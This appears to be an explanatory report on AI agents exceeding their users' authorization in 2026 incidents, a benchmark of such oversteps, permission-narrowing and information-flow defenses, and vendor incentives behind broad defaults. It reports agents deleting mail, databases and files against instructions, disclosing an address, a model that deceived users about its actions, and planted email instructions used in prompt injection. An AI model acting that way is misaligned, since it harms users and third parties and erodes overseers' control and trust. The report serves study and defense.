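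The people who see the logs tend to favor the second reading. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said on 25 September that when AI companies had claimed a system had escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had done what it was told. Singleton made a similar point about Muse. PocketOS is a counterexample because, by Crane's account, the agent broke a written rule and nobody had asked it to delete anything.

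### Losses and the limits that would have reduced them

The table covers the five incidents with users' own agents and the Instagram takeovers.

| Incident in 2026 | Access and instruction | Damage and recovery | Who bore the loss | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox, OpenClaw, February | Could delete mail; told to suggest deletions and wait | Deleted mail; recovery unclear | Yue | Read-only access would have prevented it |
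| PocketOS, Cursor, April | Had a staging environment and found a cloud token; given a routine task | Deleted the live database and backups; data back after two days | PocketOS and the car rental companies using its software | A staging-only token would have prevented it; separate backups would have shortened the outage |
| Instagram accounts, Meta's support chatbot, reported in June | Could change account email addresses; outsiders asked it to | Hackers reportedly took over accounts | Account owners | None that the owners could set on the agent; Meta could have required proof of ownership |
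| Developer's project, Claude Code, September | Could delete project files; given a task in a live project | Reportedly deleted 48,218 files; recovery unconfirmed | The developer | A folder limit probably would not have helped; a protected copy would have reduced the loss |
| Robb's keyboard, Muse, September | Could send Marketplace messages and knew his address; told to handle the sale | Gave out the address, which nobody can take back | Robb, and the buyer who made a wasted trip | Required approval before sharing an address would have prevented it, if Robb had refused |
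| Baude's course files, Claude, November | Could change and delete files; told to renumber pages | Deleted the syllabus and a year of notes; recovered through Dropbox | Baude, in time and worry | Working on a copy would have prevented the loss of the originals |

Only the agents in the Yue and PocketOS cases could have done their jobs with less access, so only the limits for those two are least privilege in the strict sense. Baude's agent needed to edit, the developer's agent probably did too, and Muse had to tell the buyer at some point where to collect the keyboard. In these three cases, copies and well-placed approvals matter more than a shorter list of permissions.

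Vendors do not appear to have paid for these losses. Meta contacted Robb to discuss what went wrong, but neither has announced a payment. In the other cases, no refund or compensation from Anthropic, Cursor or the cloud provider is publicly known. Companies may have settled claims or issued credits privately, and the lack of known payments does not show what a court would award.

The recoveries also cost vendors little. Dropbox had kept Baude's files as part of its ordinary service. Even when all the data is recovered, the user still has to find the damage, restore the files and check that nothing is missing. PocketOS got its data back but was offline for 30 hours.

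### A test in which agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents do things their users have not authorized. The researchers collected 44 real cases from social media, news reports, legal documents and research papers. They turned these into 286 tasks in ten areas of work and daily life, including travel, shopping, health care and software development.

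Each task consists of the user's instruction, a list of results that count as completing it, and a list of specific actions that fall outside it. A run counts as "out of authorization" if the agent takes any of those actions, whether or not harm follows. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code in a reply has overstepped, even if it also finds the right fix.

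The researchers deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible, but made sure the agent could finish the task without it. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal to overstep its instructions. The test therefore shows what agents do when only the instruction limits them, as in Yue's case.

The study tested four models (Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash) in three runtimes and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best combination to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

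In 36.6% of oversteps, the forbidden action, such as reacting to the user's own code submission, would have done no direct damage. The other oversteps, which could have lost money, destroyed data or exposed private information, occurred in about 12% of all runs.

In tests on 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressures and 17.6% under prompt injection. A vendor that defended only against attackers would therefore miss most of the problem in these tests. Several of the everyday pressures resemble the incidents. In one, the agent has so much material to handle that an early restriction gets lost, as apparently happened to Yue. In another, the approved route takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut. The PocketOS agent faced a similar choice, since it could have asked for help with its credentials.

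Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, but agents may also ask more often on tasks where they are less likely to go wrong. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, runtime, reasoning effort and subject area. However, the simulated user could not tire of questions and always refused the forbidden action, whereas Claude Code's real users approve 97% of prompts.

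Zhang and colleagues write that someone who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one, but their test does not support that rate for ordinary use. Every task in the test contains some pressure to overstep, and 118 of the 286 include a malicious instruction, while a typical request to find a receipt has neither. But the researchers would have missed some overstepping, because they counted only the actions they had listed beforehand and the runs lasted only about five minutes, too short to show what emerges over days of work.

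A model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged the runs and agreed with a human reviewer on 97 of 100 sampled runs. In one disagreement, the user had asked the AI agent to send performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. Only the human reviewer judged that this went beyond the request. People who delegate tasks to each other have similar disagreements, so some of the 19.2% depends on how one defines going beyond a request.

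### Why incident reports cannot give a rate

Calculating how often agents cause harm requires the number of harmful sessions and the total number of sessions. Public reports give only an incomplete count of harmful sessions and no total. Suppose 100 users report that an agent destroyed their files. The reported rate is one in 10,000 if agents ran a million sessions in that time, and one in 10 million if they ran a billion. If only one victim in 50 went public, the true rate would be 50 times higher in either case.

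The victims who go public are unusual in having an audience and knowing how to describe what happened. Yue works on AI alignment, Robb makes content about technology, Baude is a well-known academic and Crane runs a software company. Someone who loses a folder of recipes may blame themselves, restore a backup or never find out which program did it.

Some harms are also easier to notice than others. A missing database stops a business within minutes, but an agent can send a private document to an attacker without deleting or changing anything. The shortage of manipulation cases may therefore mean that attacks on personal agents are rare, or that few victims have noticed them. Data subjects may also never learn that an agent disclosed something about them.

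Most reports come only from the user, who describes the instruction and the damage, often from memory or selected screenshots. The vendor has a fuller log but may not publish it, sometimes for good privacy reasons. In three of the five incidents with users' own agents, the report includes an apology or "confession" from the agent. Like the reply Yue received, these statements are weak evidence of why the agent acted.

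News coverage can make a few incidents look like many because dozens of outlets repeat the same story. Larger collections of reports reduce that problem but not others. For example, the 290 reports behind *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* can show which failures recur, such as automatic approval, but not how many sessions passed without damage.

The test by Zhang and colleagues does have a known total number of situations, but they drew these from public cases, which they acknowledge may reflect the failures people chose to document and share. Anthropic's comparison of manual and automatic approval used real sessions, but only ones its systems had flagged. Vendors could produce a much better figure by randomly sampling all sessions from users who agree to it, checking for harm the user did not ask for, and publishing both the number of sessions checked and the number in which they found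 such harm.

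## Can an agent do useful work with narrower access?

An agent can often do useful work with narrower access. In December 2025, four of ChatGPT's connectors had access to almost twice as many operations as their features needed, so OpenAI could have narrowed that access without users losing any features. Further limits lead to extra prompts, delays or unfinished tasks, though better designs have reduced these drawbacks. In a test with GPT-5, an agent protected against prompt injection finished 72.7% of its tasks without any human approvals. An ordinary agent finished about as many, but needed a person to approve its actions. The drawbacks also matter for liability, because a claimant may have to show that a safer design was workable.

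### Ways to narrow access

An agent can start with permission to read and ask for permission to write only when it has something to write. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to reply to the latest email about an event. The agent plans to list and open messages, so it requests read-only access to Gmail. The email contains a planted instruction to delete it after replying. The agent adds this to its plan and then has to ask for permission to send and delete. A user who wanted only a reply can notice the word "delete" and refuse. However, the second request interrupts the user again, and in this example refusing it ends the task, so the reply is never sent.

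Access can also end with the task. MiniScope, a system built by Zhu and colleagues, lets the user allow a scope once, for the current session, or always. It keeps session permissions in a temporary copy and discards them when the session ends, so the user has to approve the same access again in the next session. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. The upper end of that range would risk prompt fatigue.

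The user can choose a folder for the agent to work in and have the operating system block changes to files elsewhere, as Codex's sandbox does. The user copies in whatever the task needs and collects the results afterward. Much coding work can be done this way, and in OpenAI's own use, Codex rarely needed to leave its sandbox. The arrangement is poorly suited to a task such as finding duplicate photographs across a whole disk, and it does not protect files inside the chosen folder.

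An email agent can write drafts and leave a person to check and send them. A wrong name or date then does no harm unless the person sends it. This is less convenient, because routine replies need the user's attention and a task that runs overnight has to wait until morning. The limit is weaker if the email provider's scope for writing drafts also permits sending, because then only the vendor's software stops the agent from sending.

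Backups limit the damage from a mistake without narrowing the agent's access. The user or vendor has to make the copy before the agent starts, store it where the agent's credentials do not work, and keep older versions so that a damaged file does not replace a good one. Dropbox gave Baude this protection, while the PocketOS agent erased the company's backups along with its database. Backups also take storage, and the user can still lose any work done since the last copy, which could be a full day's work with daily backups.

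An undo button works only if the service keeps the earlier state and the agent cannot erase it. Even then, it cannot undo a disclosure, such as revealing a home address to a stranger. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that examines suspicious text in a temporary branch of its work and then discards the branch. This protects the agent's later decisions but does not reverse anything the agent did in the outside world while working in the branch.

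### How MiniScope chooses scopes

Choosing the narrowest scopes by hand is difficult. Gmail has 79 operations and 10 scopes, according to Zhu and colleagues, and 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations can run under alternative scopes. MiniScope automates the choice:

1. It takes from each provider's public documentation a list of the operations that each scope allows.
2. The agent's model turns the user's request into a plan that lists the tools it will call.
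3. A solver finds the least costly set of scopes that covers the plan, and MiniScope asks the user for any that the agent lacks.
4. A separate program checks every call. It forwards permitted calls with the user's real credentials, which the agent never receives.

A planted instruction can change the plan in the second step, but a fixed calculation determines the scopes, and the user has to approve any new ones.

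The third step is an integer program, a problem in which the answer must consist of whole numbers. For each scope s, let xₛ be 1 if MiniScope selects it and 0 if not. The cost cₛ is the number of operations that the scope allows. The problem is then:

Minimize Σ cₛxₛ

so that, for each tool t in the plan, Σ xₛ ≥ 1, adding up only the scopes that cover t.

The second line means that the selected scopes must include at least one that allows each tool.

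Suppose a user asks an agent to find Priya's last message and reply to it. The agent needs three tools, which search, read and send mail. An invented mail service offers four scopes:

| Scope | Needed tools it covers | Operations it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organize (search mail and edit labels) | Search | 4 |
| 2. Read | Search, read | 10 |
| 3. Send | Send | 2 |
| 4. Full access | Search, read, send | 40 |

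MiniScope would minimize 4x₁ + 10x₂ + 2x₃ + 40x₄, subject to three conditions:

- Search: x₁ + x₂ + x₄ ≥ 1
- Read: x₂ + x₄ ≥ 1
- Send: x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1

If x₄ = 1, full access meets all three conditions and the total is at least 40. If x₄ = 0, the second condition requires x₂ = 1 and the third requires x₃ = 1. Scope 2 already covers searching, so x₁ can be 0. The total is then 10 + 2 = 12, which is less than 40, so the answer is Read plus Send.

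A simpler method is to pick the narrowest scope for each tool separately: Organize for searching, Read for reading and Send for sending, with a total score of 16. The agent could then also edit labels, which the task does not require.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that received the same documentation and plan. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose the best set of permissions 70–83% of the time, while two open models did so 20–34% of the time. MiniScope added 1–6% to an agent's running time. The tests used invented requests for ten real applications and measured permissions, delay and prompts, but not how many tasks users would have completed.

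Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to check the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered at the time. Six had more access than their tools needed:

| Connector, December 2025 | Operations its scopes allowed | Operations allowed by the smallest sufficient scopes |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
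| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and Calendar connectors could change and delete data, although OpenAI advertised them only for reading. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors requested only the access they needed, which shows that narrower access was practical. Claude's Google Drive connector requested more than it needed because of an optional permission scope. OpenAI has since added features such as sending replies, so these findings no longer describe its current connectors.

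### When two sets of scopes both look smallest

MiniScope weights every operation equally, so permanently deleting a message counts the same as listing labels. Zhu and colleagues let developers use a different rule, but someone still has to decide which risks matter most.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. An agent that needs to read a project's details can use either a BigQuery scope that allows 286 operations, 144 of which change something, or a read-only Google Cloud scope that allows 565, of which Xu counts 61 as changes. MiniScope's rule would favor the first scope because it allows fewer operations. A user worried about damage might prefer the second because it allows fewer changes.

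Xu searched the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for tasks with no single smallest grant. These made up about 30% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 accounts, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. For example, to edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an agent could use a grant that allows 6 operations or one that allows 265, but the larger grant does not include all 6. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these percentages do not show how often users' agents have this problem.

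When Xu offered six models several access grants that were each sufficient for the task, the models avoided needlessly large ones in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, though they chose the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access, which would make the choice clearer but give that person more to read.

### How CaMeL and FIDES contain untrusted text

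Even the smallest set of scopes allows some misuse. An agent with permission to read and send mail can forward a private message to an attacker without exceeding either scope. MiniScope does not protect against this. CaMeL and FIDES address it with information-flow control, which labels data by where it came from and who may see it, and checks the labels before the agent acts.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in 2025. It uses two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out written instructions, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a budget to the address in Priya's latest email:

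1. The first model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program to find the email, extract the address and send the budget there.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it reaches the email, it passes the text to the second model, which has no tools.
3. The second model returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from an email, and keeps a list of who may read the budget.
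4. Before sending, the interpreter checks the recipient against that list.

A planted instruction in the email cannot add a step, because the model that wrote the program never received it. The instruction can make the second model return the attacker's address, but the interpreter will not send the budget to someone who isn't allowed to read it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a changed recipient as an example of what CaMeL blocks.

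CaMeL works best when the agent can plan before it reads anything. FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the agent adapt more to what it finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the design with a request to check three emails for a meeting invitation and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES stores the emails where the planning model cannot read them and gives that model only their reference names. A separate model without tools reads the emails and answers a yes-or-no question about whether they contain an invitation. If the answer is yes, this second model extracts the details, and the planning model passes them to the calendar by reference name.

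The planning model receives only one word from the emails, which is too little to carry an instruction such as "forward the password." The model can open an email in full, but FIDES then treats its later decisions as untrusted and blocks consequential actions.

An attacker can still influence the result. A false invitation could produce a "yes" and put a bogus meeting in the calendar. Costa and colleagues note that, when a user asks for a summary, an email could instruct the separate model to return an empty one.

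### How many tasks protected agents complete

In early tests, restricted agents completed far fewer tasks. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. An unprotected agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks and 93.3% of the Slack tasks. With FIDES, the agent completed 52.5% and 47.6%. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which FIDES treats as untrusted. The number of successful attacks fell from 152 to zero.

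*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that such comparisons are unfair because they let the unprotected agent act freely, although many products require a person to approve consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted approvals as well as completed tasks. They also built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES in which the planning model receives the security rules and can take them into account. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to vouch for an entire email, so an email listing ten errands may need one approval instead of ten.

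| Agent using GPT-5 | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Tasks completed with no approvals | Total approvals in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before consequential actions | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

By this measure, PRUDENTIA reduced interruptions by 86% and completed more tasks. But its advantage depends on knowing which data to distrust, and Kolluri and colleagues specified that for the test. They also assumed that people would correctly stop attacks and approve harmless actions, which real users often fail to do. PRUDENTIA also used much more computing. With GPT-4o, it cost about four to ten times as much per task as an ordinary agent with information-flow checks, though its average cost per task was at most seven cents in each of the four areas.

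Other recent results vary with the model and the task. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls CaMeL's loss of completed tasks "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. In *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL did poorly with MiniMax-M2.7, usually gathering the information and blocking the attack but stopping before it finished the user's task. A vendor that runs its agent on a weaker model may therefore lose more completed tasks by adopting such a design.

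Long tasks are also harder. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss grows with the number of tool calls, because untrusted data has more chances to restrict later steps. Giving the sensitive tools to separate agents can reduce the loss. When APPA blocks an action, it looks for a permitted way to continue, such as cleaning the data or requesting approval for that one action. Kravchenko and colleagues report that it completed 64.2–91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs.

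These percentages come from different tasks, models and rules, so they can't be used to rank the designs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds no agreed way to evaluate least privilege in agents. It recommends measuring wrongly refused actions, delay and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

### Predicting what a user would allow

An agent can also reduce permission prompts by predicting the user's answers. Wu and colleagues built a system that predicted participants' data-sharing decisions with 85.1% accuracy by combining a user's earlier decisions with those of people who made similar choices. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for the user, and decisions from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%.

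The system can share something the user would have withheld, or withhold something the user would have shared. Wu and colleagues report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If "share" counts as the positive answer, precision is the proportion of shared items that the user would have agreed to share, and recall is the proportion of agreeable items that the system shared. Combined with the overall accuracy, these figures imply roughly the following results for 1,000 decisions:

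| | System shares | System withholds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User would share | 593 | 103 | 696 |
| User would refuse | 46 | 258 | 304 |

Wrongly withholding an item may stall a task or require another question, but wrongly sharing one can permanently expose private information. On these figures, the system would wrongly share about 15% of the items that users wanted to keep private. A stricter confidence threshold raised accuracy to 94.4% but left some decisions unmade.

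Even a perfect predictor would copy its user's mistakes, including any habit of sharing too much. The predictions also covered only data sharing, so they are not evidence that a system could decide when to delete files or spend money.

### Limits of narrower access

The smallest permission an account provider offers is often broader than the task requires. Zhu and colleagues point out that Slack's standard permission to send a message usually lets an agent write to anyone in the workspace. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that dividing permissions more finely cannot solve this, because each permission covers a kind of action, such as sending, while a task calls for a particular message to a particular person. Its alternative, PAuth, authorizes the particular action. In tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call, but it has to infer the permitted actions from the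 user's words, which may be ambiguous.

A task can also change midway, leaving the agent with access it no longer needs. In the mail example, if the user first asks only for a search, MiniScope would choose Organize, which adds 4 to the total. If the user then asks the agent to read the message and reply, MiniScope keeps Organize and adds Read and Send, for a total of 16 instead of the 12 for Read and Send alone. The agent can still edit labels until the session ends. Such extra access seems to be uncommon with Google's scopes. In Xu's simulation of 23,448 Google workflows, choosing the narrowest option at each step led to the smallest overall grant at least 98.8% of the time.

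An agent can do some harm even with well-chosen permissions. An agent allowed to edit only one document can ruin it, and one allowed to send a single email can get its contents wrong. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control does not prevent errors that the model makes without an attacker. This is a serious gap because, in tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped more often under everyday pressures than under prompt injection.

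No research design yet has all the properties that a consumer product would need. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 systems for setting users' permissions and looked for low effort for users, formally defined rules, and fixed enforcement, meaning checks that do not depend on a model's judgment. None fully achieved all three. Twelve reduced the effort of setting permissions. Five of those also had fixed enforcement and two had formal rules, but none had both. MiniScope has formal rules and fixed enforcement but relies on the user to answer prompts. PRUDENTIA came close to meeting all three aims, but Michael and Roesner judged that it still asked too much of users.

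They think a system could combine all three. They also found that only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Most of the commercial agents they tested already offered this in some form.

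## Why do vendors choose the defaults they choose?

Vendors have commercial reasons to choose broad default permissions. An agent that does more without asking makes a better first impression, works for longer and can bring in more revenue, while the vendor may bear only part of the harm when something goes wrong. Vendors also argue that too many approval prompts lead users to switch protection off, and data from Claude Code support this claim. But vendors also have reasons to be cautious, including the risk to their reputation and account providers' rules.

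### How broad defaults raise usage and revenue

A new user may decide within minutes whether an agent is worth keeping, so vendors want it to be useful right away. A dot that needed almost no setup won over Ortiz, a journalist who had been skeptical of proactive agents. OpenAI is letting enterprise teams use dots at no extra cost until 13 January, and Ortiz suggests the company hopes they will get "hooked" too. This is one person's experience, but it shows why a vendor would want few settings and prompts in the first session.

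Fewer prompts also let an agent work unattended, since an agent that needs approval has to wait until someone responds. Anthropic says auto mode makes it more practical to leave a model such as Claude Opus 5 running for hours. One customer, Nuro, uses it for research agents that work overnight and have code changes ready for review by morning.

A vendor that charges by usage earns more when its agent runs longer. Companies are Anthropic's biggest customers, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue could weaken if they cut their spending on AI. Under a flat subscription, extra work uses more of the vendor's computing power without raising the fee, so the vendor benefits only if a more capable agent attracts new subscribers or leads existing ones to upgrade.

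Meta plans to earn money from what Muse buys. Muse is free except for heavier use or more advanced models, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that businesses would pay a fee when Muse helped them complete a sale. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a quarter of Muse's users use it daily and that their average purchase is over $200. If the fee were 2%, a figure chosen only for illustration, Meta would earn $4 on a $200 purchase and nothing on a purchase the user abandoned at an approval prompt.

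Even so, Stripe, which processes Muse's payments, says users are asked to approve the total for every purchase. Meta's interest in sales could still affect defaults with weaker safeguards, such as how much personal information Muse uses to make suggestions. More information gives Muse more chances to suggest a purchase. For example, The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe-powered checkout* describes Muse offering an unrequested shopping list based on a saved recipe.

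### Why the 25% figure does not establish cause

Anthropic reports that, among Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Anthropic attributes this to fewer interruptions. But auto mode was optional, and the people who chose it may have differed from those who did not.

Suppose the developers who chose auto mode were already submitting 50 pull requests a month, while the others submitted 40. The first group would be 25% ahead even if auto mode had no effect. Enthusiastic users of agents probably try new features early and delegate more work. Submitting a lot of code could also lead developers to choose auto mode, since those who submit the most see the most permission prompts and have the most reason to avoid them.

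Pull requests are also a rough measure of useful work, because an agent can split one change into three or submit code that colleagues reject. Anthropic does not report how many of the additional requests the customers accepted, or how long people spent reviewing them.

Assigning teams to the two modes at random would give a much better answer. Anthropic changed the default for Team plans in August and for Enterprise plans later, which also allows a weaker test. Comparing how much each group's output changed in the weeks between would control for lasting differences between the groups, but not for other events that affected only one of them.

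Auto mode probably saves some time, because an agent does not work while it waits for approval. The evidence does not show how much time it saves.

### Reputation and business customers

An agent's users have to trust the vendor with their accounts, so bad publicity can reduce its sales. In September, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. OpenAI launched its agent, dots, the next day, and its executives reassured people that dots would use GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said to expect a product "for billions of people someday," so the company could lose many future customers too.

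This pressure is weaker for harms that users rarely notice, such as leaks.

Business customers can demand more caution because their administrators review changes, which is why Anthropic switched Enterprise plans to auto mode later than other plans. But businesses do not always want tighter settings. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

### Account providers' rules

An account provider can limit the permissions a vendor asks for by requiring narrower access as a condition of connecting to its service. Google tells developers to request only the permissions their existing features need, and not to "future proof" their access for features they haven't built. Its rule that apps should ask for access when they need it also applies to agents, and Google's examples include having users confirm when an agent uses a tool.

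Google has stricter rules for "restricted" scopes, which include any Gmail scope that lets an app read messages. Apps with these scopes must pass a yearly security check, according to Google's *Security Assessment*. Google also requires protection against prompt injection, and bans apps from using the data for advertising or to train general AI models. These two bans remove some commercial reasons to collect more mail than a task needs.

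A vendor that breaks Google's rules can lose its access to Gmail, a serious loss for an email assistant. Even so, Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector had more access than it needed. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers to provide evidence if they want an exception, so Google may have accepted a reason for the wider access, or its review may have missed the problem.

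These rules also do not cover what an agent can do after signing in to a website through a browser. Google has its own agents, so its restrictions on outside apps also affect its competitors.

### Computing costs and regulators

Computing costs limit how much work an agent does more than they limit what it can access. Altman told Ortiz that OpenAI first offered dots only to Pro subscribers partly because dots need so much computing power. A vendor short of capacity might reduce the number of users or the length of background tasks but still give each agent access to a whole mailbox.

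Safeguards also use computing power. Auto mode's reviewer adds a small cost to each action it checks, which Anthropic originally passed on to users. In August, the company stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for the reviewer, which removed a small financial reason to prefer bypass mode.

Regulators can delay a launch, which costs the vendor sales. Dots reached the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in December, about two months after their US launch, because regulatory approvals took extra time. Ortiz does not report whether regulators obtained any change to the defaults.

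### When the vendor gains and others lose

Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the idea to agents, whose actions can affect people who never authorized them. It adds that such harm is hard to trace to one party, because the model, the text it read, the access it had and the lack of review may all have contributed. In the PocketOS case, for example, four companies could have prevented the deletion.

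A simple model shows how this affects the choice of default. Suppose a vendor is considering a broader default, and compare it with the narrower one:

- R is the vendor's added revenue, after computing costs.
- H is the expected added harm, meaning the chance of each harm multiplied by its size.
- s is the share of that harm the vendor bears, through compensation, refunds or lost customers.
- B is the total added benefit to everyone, including the vendor, before subtracting the harm.

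The vendor gains if **R > sH**. Society as a whole gains only if **B > H**.

Suppose the broader default gives each user $15 of benefit a year (B) and the vendor charges $6 more for it (R), with no additional computing cost. The default also creates a 2% chance of a $1,000 loss, so the expected harm is $20 (H). If the vendor bears a tenth of that harm, its expected cost is $2 and it gains $4 per user, even though society loses $5 per user because the expected harm exceeds the benefit.

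| Case | H | s | Vendor's cost, sH | Vendor's choice when R = $6 | Effect of the broader default on society when B = $15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $20 | 0.1 | $2 | Broad | $5 loss |
| Vendor bears more of the harm | $20 | 0.4 | $8 | Narrow | $5 loss, which the vendor's choice avoids |
| Safer agent | $10 | 0.1 | $1 | Broad | $5 gain |
| Safer agent, but the vendor bears most of the harm | $10 | 0.7 | $7 | Narrow | $5 gain, which the vendor's choice gives up |

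In the starting case, the vendor chooses a different default once s exceeds 0.3. The last row shows that a higher share can also discourage a useful default, because the vendor receives only $6 of the $15 benefit. The vendor might avoid this by raising the price. The value of s depends partly on the vendor's terms and liability law.

The result also changes if users can see the risk. Suppose that, of the $20 in expected harm, the vendor bears $2, users bear $15 and outsiders bear $3. Users gain $9 from the broader setting after paying the vendor, but they bear $15 in expected harm. If they knew this, they would refuse the setting or choose another product. The vendor would lose its $6 and prefer the narrow default, even with s at 0.1.

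Information does not help in the same way if outsiders bear most of the harm. If outsiders bear $15 of it and users bear $3, users come out $6 ahead, so they have a selfish reason to keep the broad setting even though society loses $5.

The same reasoning applies to spending on safeguards. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models the expected harm from agents to platforms and third parties as ρ₀/(1 + ρ₁i), where i is the agent maker's investment, ρ₀ is the expected harm without any investment, and ρ₁ measures how effectively investment reduces it. If ρ₀ is $20 and ρ₁ is 1, the first unit of investment cuts expected harm from $20 to $10. If that unit costs $2, the investment is worthwhile for society, but a vendor that bears a tenth of the harm saves only $1 and so has no financial reason to make it.

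Competition may encourage companies to invest more in safety, at least when they bear the cost of their own accidents. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that supplies several competing firms. The firms bear the cost of accidents, so a safer product lowers their costs and helps them win business from one another. As a result, they generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The AI provider may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of making its model safer.

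Tsoy's result may not apply to consumer agents if users and outsiders bear most of the losses, because a vendor that pays for few accidents saves little by preventing them. No vendor is known to have paid compensation in the incidents of 2026. This suggests that the vendors' share of the losses, s, was low in those cases, although lost customers and private settlements would raise it.

### How often people keep a default

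A vendor's default matters mainly when users don't choose their own settings. Research suggests that defaults often influence people, but by very different amounts. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, usually considered medium to large. Some studies found no significant effect, and two found that people moved away from the default.

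The effect of nudges, a wider group of methods for influencing choices that includes defaults, is less certain. A 2022 meta-analysis found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, but two reanalyses put it near zero after correcting for possible unpublished studies. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) argues that those near-zero averages hide real effects, because the corrections assume many unpublished negative results. It estimates an effect of 0.37 for positive results, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. These figures include methods very different from defaults, such as changing portion sizes in a cafeteria, so they cannot establish how strong defaults are.

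*Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, 2026) found that automatically enrolling low-income workers in Germany's public pension system raised participation by 23 percentage points, although most people still opted out. The effect was weaker when opting out was easy and stronger among people who did not know whether they were enrolled.

A default can also matter less over time. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) studied US workplace retirement plans, some of which automatically raised employees' savings rates. Only 40% of employees with that default accepted the first increase.

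Many Claude Code users abandoned its original default by writing broad rules or turning on bypass mode, probably because the default kept interrupting them. A user might meet the approval setting dozens of times a day, which makes it harder to ignore than a pension setting that a worker can forget about for years.

Broad defaults may last longer than narrow ones because an agent that reads a whole mailbox without asking gives its user no regular reminder to change the setting. Privacy research is consistent with this. In a meta-analysis of 54 papers, Ioannou found that nudges to share personal information worked better than nudges to withhold it. But the research did not test agents, and there are no comparable figures for how many people tighten a broad agent default.

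### Why a looser default may reduce harm

Anthropic bases its safety argument for auto mode on how users behaved under the old default. A strict default provides less protection than it appears to once many people have turned off the prompts. Gusto says it adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks altogether.

As a rough calculation, suppose dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions and a quarter of sessions use bypass mode, about the share Anthropic reported. Even if people caught every dangerous command in the other sessions, manual review would stop only 75% of the total. Auto mode's reviewer stopped 89% in Anthropic's test. At that rate, auto mode would stop more than perfect manual review if fewer than about 16% of sessions still bypassed it. Real users are far from perfect reviewers, so auto mode's actual advantage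 is probably larger.

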